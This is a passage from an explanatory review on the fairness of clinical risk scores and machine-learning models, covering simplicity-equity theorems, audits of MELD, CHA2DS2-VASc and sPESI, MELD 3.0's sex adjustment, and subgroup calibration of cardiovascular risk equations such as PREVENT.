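### An accurate model can give D fewer beds

The last row of the table is a problem for using the first theorem to argue for machine learning. A group-blind rule based on every patient's true chance would assign beds by lottery among the 80 high-chance patients. This would achieve the best possible survival but give D only a quarter of the beds, less than the simple score did.

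In this example, no group-blind rule can improve on the lottery in both survival and D's share of beds. D makes up 43% of the low-chance patients and 25% of the high-chance patients, so moving beds from the first pool to the second raises survival but lowers D's share. A rule that improves both has to use group membership, this time in D's favour.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge this and give a similar case, in which applicants are highly valuable only if they have two features. Suppose 90% of A and 10% of D have the first feature, 80% of A and 20% of D have the second, and the groups are equally large. A rule that checks only the first feature gives D 10% of the places. When there are just enough places for the applicants with both features, a fully informed rule gives D less than 3%. They grant that this seems to support the intuition that simple rules are fairer, but call the intuition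 misleading, because a third rule, which first admits the D applicants who have both features, beats the simple rule on both measures.

That reply is mathematically correct, but a hospital would have to be willing to use the third rule. That rule passes over A patients whose chances are just as good, solely because of their group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that institutions already take some kinds of disadvantage into account, such as where applicants live or went to school, and that the law forbids using some other characteristics. A milder rule, giving seven of the 20 beds to high-chance D patients and 13 to high-chance A patients, would also work. It keeps average survival at 0.8 and gives D 35% of the beds, slightly more than the lottery does. But the hospital would still need to know who belongs to D.

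The theorem proves that a better rule exists, but not that an accurate model fitted to data is that rule. A hospital that replaces a simple score with a more accurate group-blind model may reduce D's share of beds.

Machine-learning models simplify too, which is another reason the theorem does not favour them over simple scores. The theorem's general version covers any score that ignores group, pools patients with different true values and ranks the pools by their true averages. A decision tree, for example, usually stops dividing patients when the pools get too small to give reliable estimates, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan count this as simplification that harms equity in the same way. Even if a coarse score and a fine one both have a better alternative, neither has to be better than the other.

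### Assumptions about the patients and the score

The argument requires D to be disadvantaged at every level of the true value, not only on average. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a population in which A's average is 0.182 and D's is 0.174, but D has more of the very best candidates. If a score uses only the more important of two features, knowing a candidate's group favours D in both cells, and using that knowledge improves both accuracy and D's share. The second theorem fails for such a population. A hospital would find it hard to check whether the condition holds, because it concerns true survival chances and the hospital has only estimates.

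The results also assume that a score gives each cell its true average. A point total such as CURB-65 can come close. Patients can score two points for confusion and fast breathing or for low blood pressure and old age, so those with two points do not form a cell in the narrow sense. The general version of the theorem still applies, though, if survival falls with each extra point. Weighted formulas fit the assumption less well, because a regression's prediction need not equal the average outcome of the patients who receive it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to linear formulas, which matters for medicine because many clinical scores come from regressions.

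For some scores in the general version, every better rule has to move some D patients up the list without moving others in D who have exactly the same features. A lottery could decide who moves, but this gives up one of the main attractions of a simple score, that it applies the same rule to everyone.

### Knowing the true chances

The largest practical assumption is that somebody knows the true values. Suppose a model in the bed example correctly classifies only 60% of high-chance D patients and 60% of low-chance ones. It will flag 12 of the 20 high-chance D patients and 12 of the 30 low-chance ones as high-chance. Flagged D patients then have an average chance of 0.60, so giving them the 20 beds saves slightly fewer lives than the lottery. Putting flagged D patients first saves more lives than the lottery only if the model correctly classifies at least 63% of each kind. A model could easily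 fall short of that for a group with few patients in its training data.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, study decisions such as lending and measure equity by the difference between groups' selection rates. They prove that, for a fixed population with known outcomes, there is a rule that is at least as useful as the original and has no such difference, unless the original is already extremely accurate. But they warn against assuming that such rules are "always available or easy to find". A flexible enough rule can look perfect on past data by picking out the individuals who turned out well, but it would be useless for the next applicant. A complex model may therefore beat a simple one on old records only because it has memorised them.

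Their results on searching are more encouraging. Finding the rule with the smallest difference is computationally intractable in general, but finding one very close to it is feasible when the developer knows the population fully. In an experiment on a standard dataset, they retrained a random forest up to 100 times on resampled data and kept the version with the smallest difference on separate records. The difference also tended to shrink on new data, with no loss of usefulness. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, add a way to decide when to stop, by estimating an upper limit on what further retraining could gain. A hospital could try the same kind of search, but its success would come from deliberately looking for a smaller difference, which ordinary model fitting does not do.

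The argument also requires that the model learn to predict the true value. If the label is faulty, extra inputs can make a model better at predicting the label and worse at predicting the true value. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove that this happens under certain conditions, for example when an input raises the recorded outcome but is associated with a lower true outcome among otherwise similar people. They also trained two models to predict medical costs as a stand-in for medical need, one with 150 inputs and one with 128 that left out past costs and demographic details. The smaller model found more high-need patients and enrolled more Black patients at every programme size they tested. A model with 128 inputs is not a simple score, but the result contradicts the idea that adding information always helps the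 disadvantaged group.

*SoK* (2023), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy in machine learning, accepts that simplicity and fairness conflict in theory but describes the practical trade-off as complex and dependent on the data.

### When a bigger share is not a benefit

D's share of the places is a reasonable measure of equity only when a place is worth having, as in rationing. Even then, it can mislead. In the bed example, the group-blind rule with full information gives D five beds, fewer than the lottery's average of 6.7. But those five go to patients with better chances, so the expected number of survivors among D patients with beds rises from 3.7 to 4.0.

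When doctor and patient both want the most accurate estimate, a larger share may not benefit a group. For diabetes screening, *Designing equitable algorithms* reports that leaving race and ethnicity out of a risk model would deny screening to nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit from it, and would screen about 9% of white patients who could expect a net cost. As in the second theorem, simplification creates a reason to use group membership, but here using it improves decisions for both groups. The theorem's harm to D arises because the groups compete for places.

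Other researchers measure equity by error rates. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, call a rule fairer if the two groups' error rates are closer together, and more accurate if both rates are lower. They prove that if knowing a person's group adds no information once the inputs are known, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan assume, then any change to the most accurate rule that narrows the gap must cause more errors in both groups.

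They give an example in which a simpler rule is fairer in this sense. A test identifies the right decision for everyone in one group but for only 60% of the other, so the error rates are 0% and 40%. Without the test, every decision is a coin toss and both rates are 50%. If a regulator cares only about the gap, and can control the inputs but cannot let the rule use group membership, the best choice is to ban the test. Banning a medical test would be hard to defend, though, when it leaves both groups with more wrong decisions. But if the rule may use group membership, leaving out an informative input is never the best choice, as long as the input would change the right decision for some people in the worse-off group. The regulator can then allow the information in a form that differs between groups. In the version published in 2026, Liang and colleagues conclude that lowering accuracy for both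 groups can be justified on fairness grounds only when the inputs are skewed, meaning roughly that one group has fewer errors even under the rule that is best for the other.

### Human categories

Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their argument from algorithms to people. People also think in categories that fix a few features and ignore the rest, and a stereotype treats distinguishable people as alike. They write that when we require a model to be simple, we are "effectively asking it to construct stereotypes from the data". A doctor who thinks of a patient as "frail and elderly" also puts the patient in a cell and averages over everyone who fits the description.

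If the disadvantage condition holds, such a doctor has the same reason as the user of a simple score to let group membership count against D. Replacing a score with unaided judgement therefore avoids the problem only if the doctor notices and correctly weighs the features that the score ignored. Doctors do see things that no short score records, such as how a patient looks and moves, but the mathematics cannot establish whether they use this information accurately and equally well for every group.

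## How 690 clinical instruments were developed, and three re-examined at Stanford

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorems concern possible rules. To find out how equitable the scores in daily use are, researchers must examine how developers built them and then test them on each patient group separately.

*Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* (Obra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined how the 690 instruments listed in March 2023 on MDCalc, a website where clinicians look up scores and calculators, were developed. The researchers traced each instrument to the study that first described its development, and found the full text for 652. They recorded who took part, who wrote the study, what the inputs were and how the developers measured the outcome. They left out later validation studies.

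The median instrument has five inputs, and the longest has 48. The development cohorts ranged from five people to 490,768, and half had fewer than 853 patients. Half of the instruments date from 2017 or later, and the oldest is from 1917. MDCalc also lists plain calculations and rating scales for conditions such as depression, so not all of the instruments are risk scores.

Of the participants, 73% were White and 55% were male. Compared with the US population, White people were over-represented and Latino people under-represented. Men outnumbered women in 242 (65%) of the 374 instruments with a breakdown by sex. Twenty-five cohorts included only one sex, mostly for conditions such as testicular torsion or ovarian cancer, but also for the Hamilton scale for depression.

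Only 13 of the 690 instruments (1.9%) use race or ethnicity as an input, while about a third use age. The dispute over race coefficients therefore concerns very few instruments. If the others work less well for some groups, deleting race from formulas will not fix that.

For 177 instruments (26%), measuring the outcome required follow-up after the first visit. In 107 of these the developers relied on existing records or registries, but in 70 they had to telephone at least some patients or see them again. Patients are harder to reach if they lack a reliable phone or transport, or don't share a language with the researchers. The developers of the Canadian CT Head Rule, which helps doctors decide who needs a scan after a minor head injury, excluded patients they could not reach. If those patients had worse outcomes than the rest, the rule would understate the risk for people like them. An audit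 missing the same patients would not detect the error.

### What a skewed cohort proves

A skewed cohort is a reason to test an instrument on the people left out, but it does not prove that the instrument works badly for them. Obra and colleagues decline to call a design choice biased until someone demonstrates unequal performance. An earlier version of their paper had a blunter title, *Systematic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development*.

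A skewed cohort does harm when the inputs predict the outcome differently in an underrepresented group, or when that group has a higher or lower risk for reasons the inputs do not capture. A mostly male cohort will give low blood pressure about the right weight for both sexes if it is an equally bad sign in both, but if it is a worse sign in women, the fitted weight will suit men better. Matching the cohort exactly to the US population would not remove this problem, because Black patients would still be a small minority.

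Comparing a cohort with the US population is also questionable. Some diseases are more common in men, so a cohort of typical patients should be mostly male. A cohort that matches patients in one region may also not match those in another. The Kruis score for irritable bowel syndrome came from a mostly female cohort, which suits Western countries, where the condition is more common in women. In Asia, as Obra and colleagues note, it is equally common in both sexes.

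The size of the cohorts may be a bigger obstacle than their composition. A cohort of 853 patients, 27% of whom are not White, includes about 230 patients from all other groups combined. If one in ten has the outcome, there are 23 cases among them. A score that identifies 21 of the 23 has a sensitivity of 91%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 99%. The developers of a typical instrument could not have shown that it worked equally well for Black, Latino and Asian patients even if they had tried.

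### Who reports results by group

Obra and colleagues did not count how many of the 690 development studies reported performance by subgroup, so the rate can't be compared directly with that for machine learning. But the machine-learning rate is low, which limits how much lower the rate for the older instruments could be. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* rated 8 of 121 studies as addressing equity fully and another 8 as addressing it partly. Some of the work in the fully rated studies was thorough. One study checked discrimination, calibration and error rates in three clinical settings by sex, ethnicity and combinations of the two. Another compared patients by homelessness and neighbourhood.

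The count depends somewhat on the coding. Two studies in the "partial" group reported accuracy by age, and one of these also reported it by sex and income, which seems to meet the review's definition of full reporting. Including both gives 10 of 121, or 8%. Even if no developer of a simple score had reported such results, the gap would be only eight percentage points. The comparison is also imprecise because 47 of the 121 studies used logistic regression, often alongside other methods.

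Until recently, TRIPOD, the standard reporting checklist for papers on prediction models, had no item on results by subgroup. It first appeared in 2015 and was written mainly for regression. In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) replaced it with a checklist of 27 main items that applies equally to regression and machine learning. They drafted the items from earlier guidelines, put them to two rounds of an international survey with 170 and 200 respondents, and settled the wording at a consensus meeting.

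Several of the items bear on equity. Researchers should:

- describe known health inequalities between groups and say how representative their data are;
- say whether they prepared the data and assessed the outcome in the same way for every group;
- describe any steps they took to make the model fair, including recalibration for particular groups;
- report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and discuss fairness when interpreting the results.

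These items apply to both the development and the later evaluation of a model, except recalibration, which applies only to evaluation. Anyone who publishes a new test of a forty-year-old score should therefore report results by subgroup, as should the developer of a neural network. But TRIPOD+AI covers only what a paper reports, and Collins and colleagues say that it is not a tool for judging quality. A team that did nothing about fairness can comply by saying so. The checklist also does not apply to scores that hospitals already use but nobody is studying. For those, Obra and colleagues propose adapting the "model card" used in machine learning, which briefly summarizes what a model is for and how well it performs, and adding known differences between groups.

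### Three scores, two hospitals

*Investigating Real-world Consequences of Biases in Commonly Used Clinical Calculators* (2023) reports a Stanford audit of three popular scores by sex and race. None of the three original papers had reported validation by these groups.

MELD, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, uses blood tests to predict death within 90 days, and the United States uses it to rank people waiting for a liver. Patients who score below 15 have the lowest priority, and hospitals tend not to put them on the waiting list. CHA2DS2-VASc estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat, and doctors use it to decide who should take an anticoagulant. It is named for its inputs, which are heart failure, hypertension, age, diabetes, previous stroke, vascular disease and sex category, with a point for being female. sPESI, a simplified severity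 index for blood clots in the lung, predicts death within 30 days. Patients who score 0 may be candidates for early discharge.

The researchers recreated each score's original selection criteria in Stanford's records and calculated the scores from data available on the day of diagnosis. They then compared groups by C statistic and by the rate of bad outcomes among patients whom the guideline would have left untreated or sent home. The bad outcome was death for MELD and sPESI, and stroke for CHA2DS2-VASc.

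| Score and group | C statistic (95% interval) | Bad outcomes among patients below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| MELD, women | 0.77 (0.70–0.84) | 2.07% |
| MELD, men | 0.82 (0.72–0.90) | 1.21% |
| MELD, White patients | 0.77 (0.66–0.87) | 2.42% |
| CHA2DS2-VASc, women | 0.69 (0.68–0.69) | 1.91% (newer guideline) |
| CHA2DS2-VASc, men | 0.65 (0.64–0.65) | higher than women's (newer guideline) |
| CHA2DS2-VASc, Hispanic patients | 0.73 (0.70–0.76) | 3.30% (older guideline), 1.78% (newer) |
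| sPESI, Black patients | 0.50 (0.40–0.61) | too few patients |
| sPESI, Asian patients | 0.62 (0.54–0.69) | too few patients |
| sPESI, White patients | 0.58 (0.55–0.61) | 12.77% |
| sPESI, Hispanic patients | 0.58 (0.50–0.66) | lower than White patients' |

The scores did not always perform worst for the groups that medical research tends to neglect. MELD had its lowest C statistic among White patients, who also had the highest death rate below its threshold, although there were too few Black patients to judge its performance for them. CHA2DS2-VASc ranked patients by risk less accurately among men than among women.

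sPESI did badly for everyone. Its C statistic was 0.75 in the original study but 0.58 at Stanford, and an earlier pooled analysis had found 0.57. For Black patients it was no better than a coin toss, but the best result for any group was only 0.62. A score can have small gaps between groups because it tells doctors little about any of them.

### Best ranked, and most strokes

CHA2DS2-VASc had its highest C statistic in Hispanic patients, but they also had the highest rate of stroke among patients left without an anticoagulant under the older 2014 US guideline. Both can be true because the C statistic covers the whole range of scores, while the guideline used a single cutoff, recommending anticoagulants from a score of 2. Hispanic patients at Stanford who scored 1 fell just below that cutoff, and their risk of stroke was slightly higher than that of Hispanic patients with other scores.

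An invented example shows how little strokes among low-scoring patients can affect the C statistic. Suppose 950 of 1,000 patients score 2 or more, 38 of them have strokes, and the score ranks these 950 with a C statistic of 0.75. The other 50 score 1 and are not treated. If none of the 50 has a stroke, the C statistic for all 1,000 is 0.76. If two of them do, the C statistic drops only to 0.73, but the stroke rate among untreated patients rises from zero to 4%. Most patients in the Stanford cohort also scored 2 or more, because heart failure and diabetes each add a point and at least 70% of patients had both (77% had heart failure and 93% had diabetes).

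The 2020 guideline raised the threshold for women to 3 and left it at 2 for men. Under it, the stroke rate among untreated Hispanic patients fell from 3.30% to 1.78%, and the researchers write that the disparity vanishes. But the change did not offer treatment to anyone new. It only added women who score 2 to the untreated group. A rough calculation from the confidence intervals gives about 25 strokes among 770 untreated Hispanic patients under the older guideline and about 28 among 1,600 under the newer one. The rate fell because the group now included many women at low risk. Hispanic men who scored 1 had the same risk as before, and the guideline still did not recommend treatment for them.

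A rate among untreated patients can therefore improve without anyone being better off. To judge a change in threshold, an auditor also needs the number of strokes and the number of people treated, or a measure such as net benefit that combines them.

### How much the Stanford numbers can bear

The study reports P values below .001 for differences that look uncertain given its own confidence intervals. On MELD, for example, the interval for women (0.70 to 0.84) lies almost entirely within the one for men (0.72 to 0.90). Intervals can overlap even when a difference is real, but with this much overlap, such a small P value is not credible.

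The likely cause is the way the researchers ran the test. To get confidence intervals, they used bootstrapping, which meant drawing 1,000 new samples from the same patients and recalculating the result for each. They then compared groups with Welch's t test, which compares the averages of two sets of values. Since each group has only one C statistic, they probably entered the 1,000 recalculated ones as if each came from new patients. With enough resampling, that method will make any difference look significant. Working back from the published intervals gives a one-sided P value of about 0.2 for the sex difference in MELD's C statistic and about 0.15 for the difference in deaths, which seems to be based on about eight deaths in each sex. The P value for the gap between Black and White patients on sPESI is about 0.08. The difference between women and men on CHA2DS2-VASc remains significant,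 as does the high C statistic for Hispanic patients.

All the patients came from two hospitals in one health system. Heart failure and diabetes were more common in the CHA2DS2-VASc cohort than in the study that produced the score, where 24% of patients had heart failure and 17% had diabetes. The sPESI result for White patients is also odd. About one in eight of those who scored 0 died within a month, even though a score of 0 means that a patient has none of the score's warning signs, such as cancer or low blood oxygen. Missing data could explain part of this, because a patient with an incomplete record will score 0 if the software treats unrecorded problems as absent. The researchers matched their records to a national file of deaths but describe no such match for strokes, so they may have missed strokes treated at other hospitals.

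The outcomes also reflect the care patients received, which may not have followed their scores. Some people below the threshold may have taken anticoagulants, and some with a low sPESI may have stayed in hospital. The researchers did not measure how often doctors followed the scores, and they looked only at undertreatment. The study shows that three widely used scores had gone without an audit and that at least one ranks patients more accurately in some groups than in others. It cannot show that a more complex model would do better, because the researchers did not test a machine-learning model on the same patients.

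### Adding sex to MELD

Much larger datasets support the finding that MELD serves women worse. *Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation* followed 25,943 people on the German waiting list between 2003 and 2017. Women were less likely than men to get a transplant before Germany began allocating livers by MELD (hazard ratio 0.89), and the gap was wider afterwards (0.77). A comparison over time cannot isolate the effect of the score, but one cause lies in the formula. MELD uses creatinine, a waste product of muscle, to estimate how well the kidneys work. Women have less muscle on average, so a woman with the same creatinine as a man tends to have worse kidney function. This lowered women's scores by a median of one point, a disadvantage that was not visible in the formula.

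In July 2023 the United States switched to MELD 3.0, which gives women 1.33 extra points, adds albumin (a blood protein), and caps creatinine at 3.0 instead of 4.0 mg/dL. According to *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents*, the new score correctly reclassifies 15% of women and 4% of men. The switch also required a decision about what counts as sex in the calculation. In *Reply*, Duong, Huynh and colleagues (2026) describe a new field on the registration form, "Sex for the Purposes of Adult MELD Calculation". For example, a transgender woman taking feminising hormones can register as female.

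Three sources compare results from before and after the change. Plasencia's *MELD 3.0 and PELD-CR 12 Month Monitoring Report* (2025), written for the national transplant network, compares the year before with the year after. UPMC's *MELD 3.0* (2025) summarises a study of patients newly listed during the same two years. The study excluded patients whose doctors had obtained exceptions to the score at listing. Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, measured survival over 180 days.

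| Measure | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplants per 100 person-years of waiting (Plasencia) | 78.7 | 112.0 | 92.4 | 108.9 |
| Removals for death or being too sick, per 100 person-years (Plasencia) | 19.5 | 20.6 | 16.9 | 17.2 |
| Transplant within 90 days of listing (UPMC) | 46.0% | 50.6% | 51.7% | 53.8% |
| Survival at 90 days (UPMC) | 91.5% | 92.1% | 93.6% | 93.2% |
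| Survival at 180 days (Di Napoli and colleagues) | 92.9% | 92.3% | 93.9% | 92.8% |

Women's access to transplants clearly improved. Their share of all transplants rose from 35.5% to 39.7%, and in the national figures their transplant rate caught up with men's. The evidence on deaths is weaker. Women still left the list through death or illness at a higher rate than men. The number of women who did so fell from 712 to 667, but the rate rose slightly because faster transplants also cut the total time women spent waiting.

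Di Napoli and colleagues correctly conclude that MELD 3.0 failed to close the survival gap, but in their figures the gap narrowed from 0.95 to 0.51 percentage points. Their comparison is also flawed, because they describe both periods as 443 days long but give dates that are about 324 and 417 days apart.

It is less certain whether the gains will last. *Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0* (Tanaka, Shane and Lai, 2025) analysed 60,159 candidates. Women's odds of a transplant rose relative to men's by 36% when the policy began, but the estimated gain was 18% at three months and below zero by September 2024. The study that UPMC summarises instead found signs that the disparity kept shrinking in the second half of the first year.

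Tanaka and colleagues also found that adjusting for height removed the overall difference between the sexes in transplant rates. A small person often cannot take a large donor's liver. The German study likewise found that height mattered more than creatinine or exceptions. MELD 3.0 gives every woman the same bonus whatever her height, and gives short men none. Its developers chose sex over height because they found its effect on mortality larger and more consistent. That may be the right choice for predicting death, but better prediction does not make it easier for small candidates to get a liver that fits. Giving shorter candidates extra points would compensate for their smaller choice of organs, and the score would no longer be only an estimate of risk.

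### Removing sex from CHA2DS2-VASc

The stroke score has gone in the opposite direction. CHA2DS2-VA, which the European Society of Cardiology adopted in 2024, drops the point for being female. The 2020 US guideline had in effect already cancelled that point by setting the threshold at 3 for women and 2 for men. Dropping the point lowers every woman's score by one and leaves men's scores unchanged, so CHA2DS2-VA with a single threshold of 2 selects exactly the same patients as the 2020 guideline.

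The Stanford results therefore also show the effect of the new score. Taking one point from every woman doesn't change the order among women, so the C statistics stay at 0.69 for women and 0.65 for men. Among patients below the threshold, women had fewer strokes than men, so in that cohort removing the point did not leave untreated women at higher risk than untreated men. The score still ranked men less accurately than women.

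MELD now includes a term for sex because one of its measurements means something different in women. A similar term was removed from CHA2DS2-VASc because later evidence cast doubt on whether being female raises stroke risk by itself. Requiring sex in every score, or banning it from all of them, would have made one of these two less accurate.

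## Cardiovascular risk equations across population groups

Equations that estimate the risk of heart attack and stroke guide treatment for millions of people, and researchers have tested them in studies of hundreds of thousands of patients. Groups that were too small to assess in the Stanford audit are large enough in these studies to give usable results.

### Two generations of equations

The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association published the Pooled Cohort Equations in 2013. The equations use age, total and HDL cholesterol, systolic blood pressure (weighted differently for people on treatment), diabetes and smoking to estimate the chance of a heart attack, a stroke or death from coronary heart disease within ten years. There are separate equations for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Patients of other races have no equations of their own, so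 doctors usually use the equations for white patients. US guidelines from 2019 advise doctors to consider a statin when the estimated risk is above 7.5%, and a high-intensity statin when it is above 20%.

In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced a replacement called PREVENT (Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events). It has separate equations for women and men but does not use race. The base version keeps the older risk factors and adds kidney function and statin use, plus body mass index when predicting heart failure. A fuller version can also use HbA1c, urine albumin and a social deprivation index for the patient's ZIP code. PREVENT estimates the risk of heart failure, the risk of heart attack or stroke, and the combined risk of total cardiovascular disease. It is still a simple risk score, with about ten inputs in its base version.

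US guidance on high blood pressure adopted PREVENT in 2025 and uses a 7.5% ten-year risk of total cardiovascular disease to help decide who with moderately raised pressure should take drugs. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025) were still calling for suitable statin cutoffs in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*. The cutoffs in *Machine learning predictors of post‐radiotherapy cardiotoxicity*, a 2026 study, are lower than the older ones, with low risk under 3% instead of 5% and high risk starting at 10% instead of 20%.

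### Accurate overall but not in combined groups

Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, tested the Pooled Cohort Equations on 1,021,041 Israeli patients and FRAX, which estimates the risk of a fracture from osteoporosis, on 1,116,324. They grouped patients by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Both scores were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many of these groups.

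In the study's preliminary results, a fifth of the subgroups had values above 1.49 for the Pooled Cohort Equations, on a measure where 1 is perfect, and another fifth had values below 0.81. For FRAX, the corresponding values were 1.25 and 0.87. The overall values were close to 1 (1.01 for the Pooled Cohort Equations and 0.99 for FRAX), largely because the researchers had already adjusted both scores to the local population. That adjustment left large errors in the subgroups.

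To correct these errors, Barda and colleagues adapted an algorithm that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues had proposed in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). The algorithm leaves the original score alone and adjusts its output. In its general form, it works as follows:

1. List the groups to check, including overlapping ones such as women, immigrants and immigrant women, and divide predicted risk into bands.
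2. Using patients whose outcomes are known, compare average predicted risk with observed risk in every band of every group.
3. Find a band in one group where the difference exceeds a chosen tolerance, and shift the predictions of everyone in it towards the observed risk.
4. Check all the groups again, because the people whose predictions have just changed also belong to other groups.
5. Repeat until no sufficiently large group has a band outside the tolerance.

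Suppose 1% of patients are immigrant women with predicted risks between 5% and 10%. Their average prediction is 7%, but 10% of them have the outcome. Adding three percentage points to each of their predictions closes the gap and lowers the mean squared error across all patients by 0.01 × 0.03², or 0.000009. Each correction lowers the error by at least some minimum amount, and the error cannot fall below zero, so the process has to end.

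Developers can choose how large the corrections are and when to stop. In the version in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022), each correction is a small fixed step. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* describes a version that has a tolerance of one percentage point and excludes groups that make up less than 0.1% of the sample, to avoid fitting the model to chance variation.

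Barda and colleagues calculated the corrections on 70% of the patients and tested them on the other 30%. The variance of the calibration measure across subgroups fell by 98.8% for the Pooled Cohort Equations and by 94.3% for FRAX. In the preliminary results, the middle three-fifths of subgroups had calibration values between 0.97 and 1.07 for the Pooled Cohort Equations, and neither score became worse at ranking patients.

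According to a review by Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues (2026), *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, the corrections did not cover very small minorities because the researchers set a minimum subgroup size of 5,000, and all the patients came from one health organisation, Clalit. In *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) later tested a related method on populations that differed from the one used to fit the corrections, and they report that it still reduced the average calibration error by about 72%.

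The method can even work without individual records of the outcome. In early 2020, Barda, Riesel and colleagues had a model that predicted severe respiratory infection, but almost no local data on COVID-19, so they adjusted the model's predictions to match published death rates by age and sex (*Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model*, 2020). Among 4,179 local patients followed for at least 13 weeks, the adjusted predictions were much better calibrated than the original ones.

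Recalibrating a simple risk score by subgroup makes it more complicated to use. The Pooled Cohort Equations remain a short formula, but applying them then requires a long set of corrections and the patient's ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history.

### Should error rates be equal?

Kartoun, Khurshid and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models*, tested the Pooled Cohort Equations on 3.7 million patients in the US database Explorys, 198,184 in a New England hospital network and 408,154 people in UK Biobank. They also tested CHARGE-AF, a score that predicts atrial fibrillation.

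Both scores ranked older patients less accurately. Among white women in Explorys, the C statistic of the Pooled Cohort Equations fell from 0.66 at ages 40 to 49 to 0.58 at ages 70 to 79. All the figures are low partly because the scores rely heavily on age to rank patients, and age varies little within a ten-year band.

The calibration slope, ideally 1, was 0.58 in the youngest women and 0.47 in the oldest. Kartoun and colleagues interpret this as overestimation, but the slope they used measures only whether the score exaggerates differences between patients, not whether its average estimate is too high.

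At a threshold of 7.5%, error rates differed greatly between groups. Among patients in their fifties in Explorys, the Pooled Cohort Equations had a sensitivity 38 percentage points lower for women than for men. Sensitivity was 24 points higher and specificity 24 points lower for Black patients than for white patients. CHARGE-AF doesn't use sex as an input, but it does use height and weight, which differ between the sexes. Its sensitivity at ages 65 to 74 was 31 points lower for women than for men.

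Some of these gaps would remain even if every estimate were perfect, because women in their fifties have fewer heart attacks and strokes than men of the same age.

Equalising error rates between groups can make the risk estimates worse. Agata Foryciarz and colleagues, whose study Stanford HAI summarises, compared this approach with recalibration by group. They fitted a new logistic regression to data on 25,619 people from six US cohort studies, using mostly the same inputs as the Pooled Cohort Equations. They recalibrated one version separately for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and fitted another with a penalty for differences in error rates between these four groups.

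The penalty made the error rates more similar, and the model ranked patients about as well as before. But patients with an estimated risk of 7.5% now had an observed risk of about 4%, and those with an estimated risk of 20% had an observed risk of about 44%. A doctor who followed the guideline would offer statins to some people whose risk was too low to qualify and not offer intensive treatment to others whose risk was twice the threshold.

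Recalibration by group improved the estimates for all four groups at the 7.5% threshold, but it widened the differences in error rates. At the 20% threshold, it seems to have made the estimates worse for Black men. The researchers had only 2,562 people for recalibration, few of them at high risk, whereas Barda and colleagues had hundreds of thousands.

For statins, where patient and doctor both want an accurate estimate, calibration is the better standard.

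### PREVENT in Asian and Pacific Islander adults

Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested PREVENT on 542,848 members of Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a health system, and followed them for up to ten years. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* gives these calibration ratios for total cardiovascular disease:

| Group | People | Base equation | Full equation |
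|---|---|---|---|
| White | 424,277 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander | 7,716 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Asian, all | 110,855 | 1.18 | 0.96 |
| Chinese | 13,874 | 1.29 | 0.99 |
| Filipino | 35,490 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Japanese | 5,226 | 1.23 | 0.98 |
| Korean | 5,843 | 1.39 | 1.07 |
| South Asian | 9,793 | 1.08 | 0.84 |
| Southeast Asian other than Vietnamese | 5,197 | 1.04 | 0.83 |
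| Vietnamese | 8,524 | 1.23 | 0.97 |

If the base ratios held at every level of risk, an estimate of 7.5% would mean an actual risk of about 8.9% for white patients, 8.7% for Pacific Islanders and 5.4% for Koreans. The C statistics did not reveal these differences, as they were 0.76 for white adults and Pacific Islanders and 0.77 for Asian adults.

US data often combine Asian and Pacific Islander people into one category. Pacific Islanders would make up only 6.5% of that category here, so PREVENT would appear to overestimate risk on average, even though it underestimated risk for Pacific Islanders. After adjustment for age and sex, Pacific Islanders had the highest rate of cardiovascular disease of the three main groups.

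Being well represented in the development data did not guarantee accurate estimates either. White people made up about 79% of the cohort in which the developers validated PREVENT, but the base equation underestimated the risk of White people at Kaiser by 16%. This may be partly because Au and colleagues treated the roughly 30% of patients with missing smoking status as non-smokers, which would lower the predictions for any smokers among them.

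The full equation lowered predictions for every group, by between 14% and 25%. This corrected overestimates in most Asian groups, and the ratio for Asian adults moved from 1.18 to 0.96, but it worsened the underestimates for white adults and Pacific Islanders. The Asian ratio was 40% higher than the white ratio under the base equation and 52% higher under the full one, a relative gap that a single adjustment for everyone could not close.

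In Au and colleagues' data, HbA1c was missing for 70% of Asian adults and 76% of white adults, so the full equation had little new medical information to use for most patients. These figures contradict the paper's suggestion that the full equation may have affected the groups differently because Asian adults had more missing HbA1c and urine tests.

A year earlier, Yan and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion, reporting good calibration in Asian and Hispanic subgroups among 361,778 primary care patients at Sutter Health in Northern California. Yet their ratios of predicted to observed risk ranged from 1.23 for Japanese patients to 1.54 for Chinese patients, so the errors look larger than those at Kaiser.

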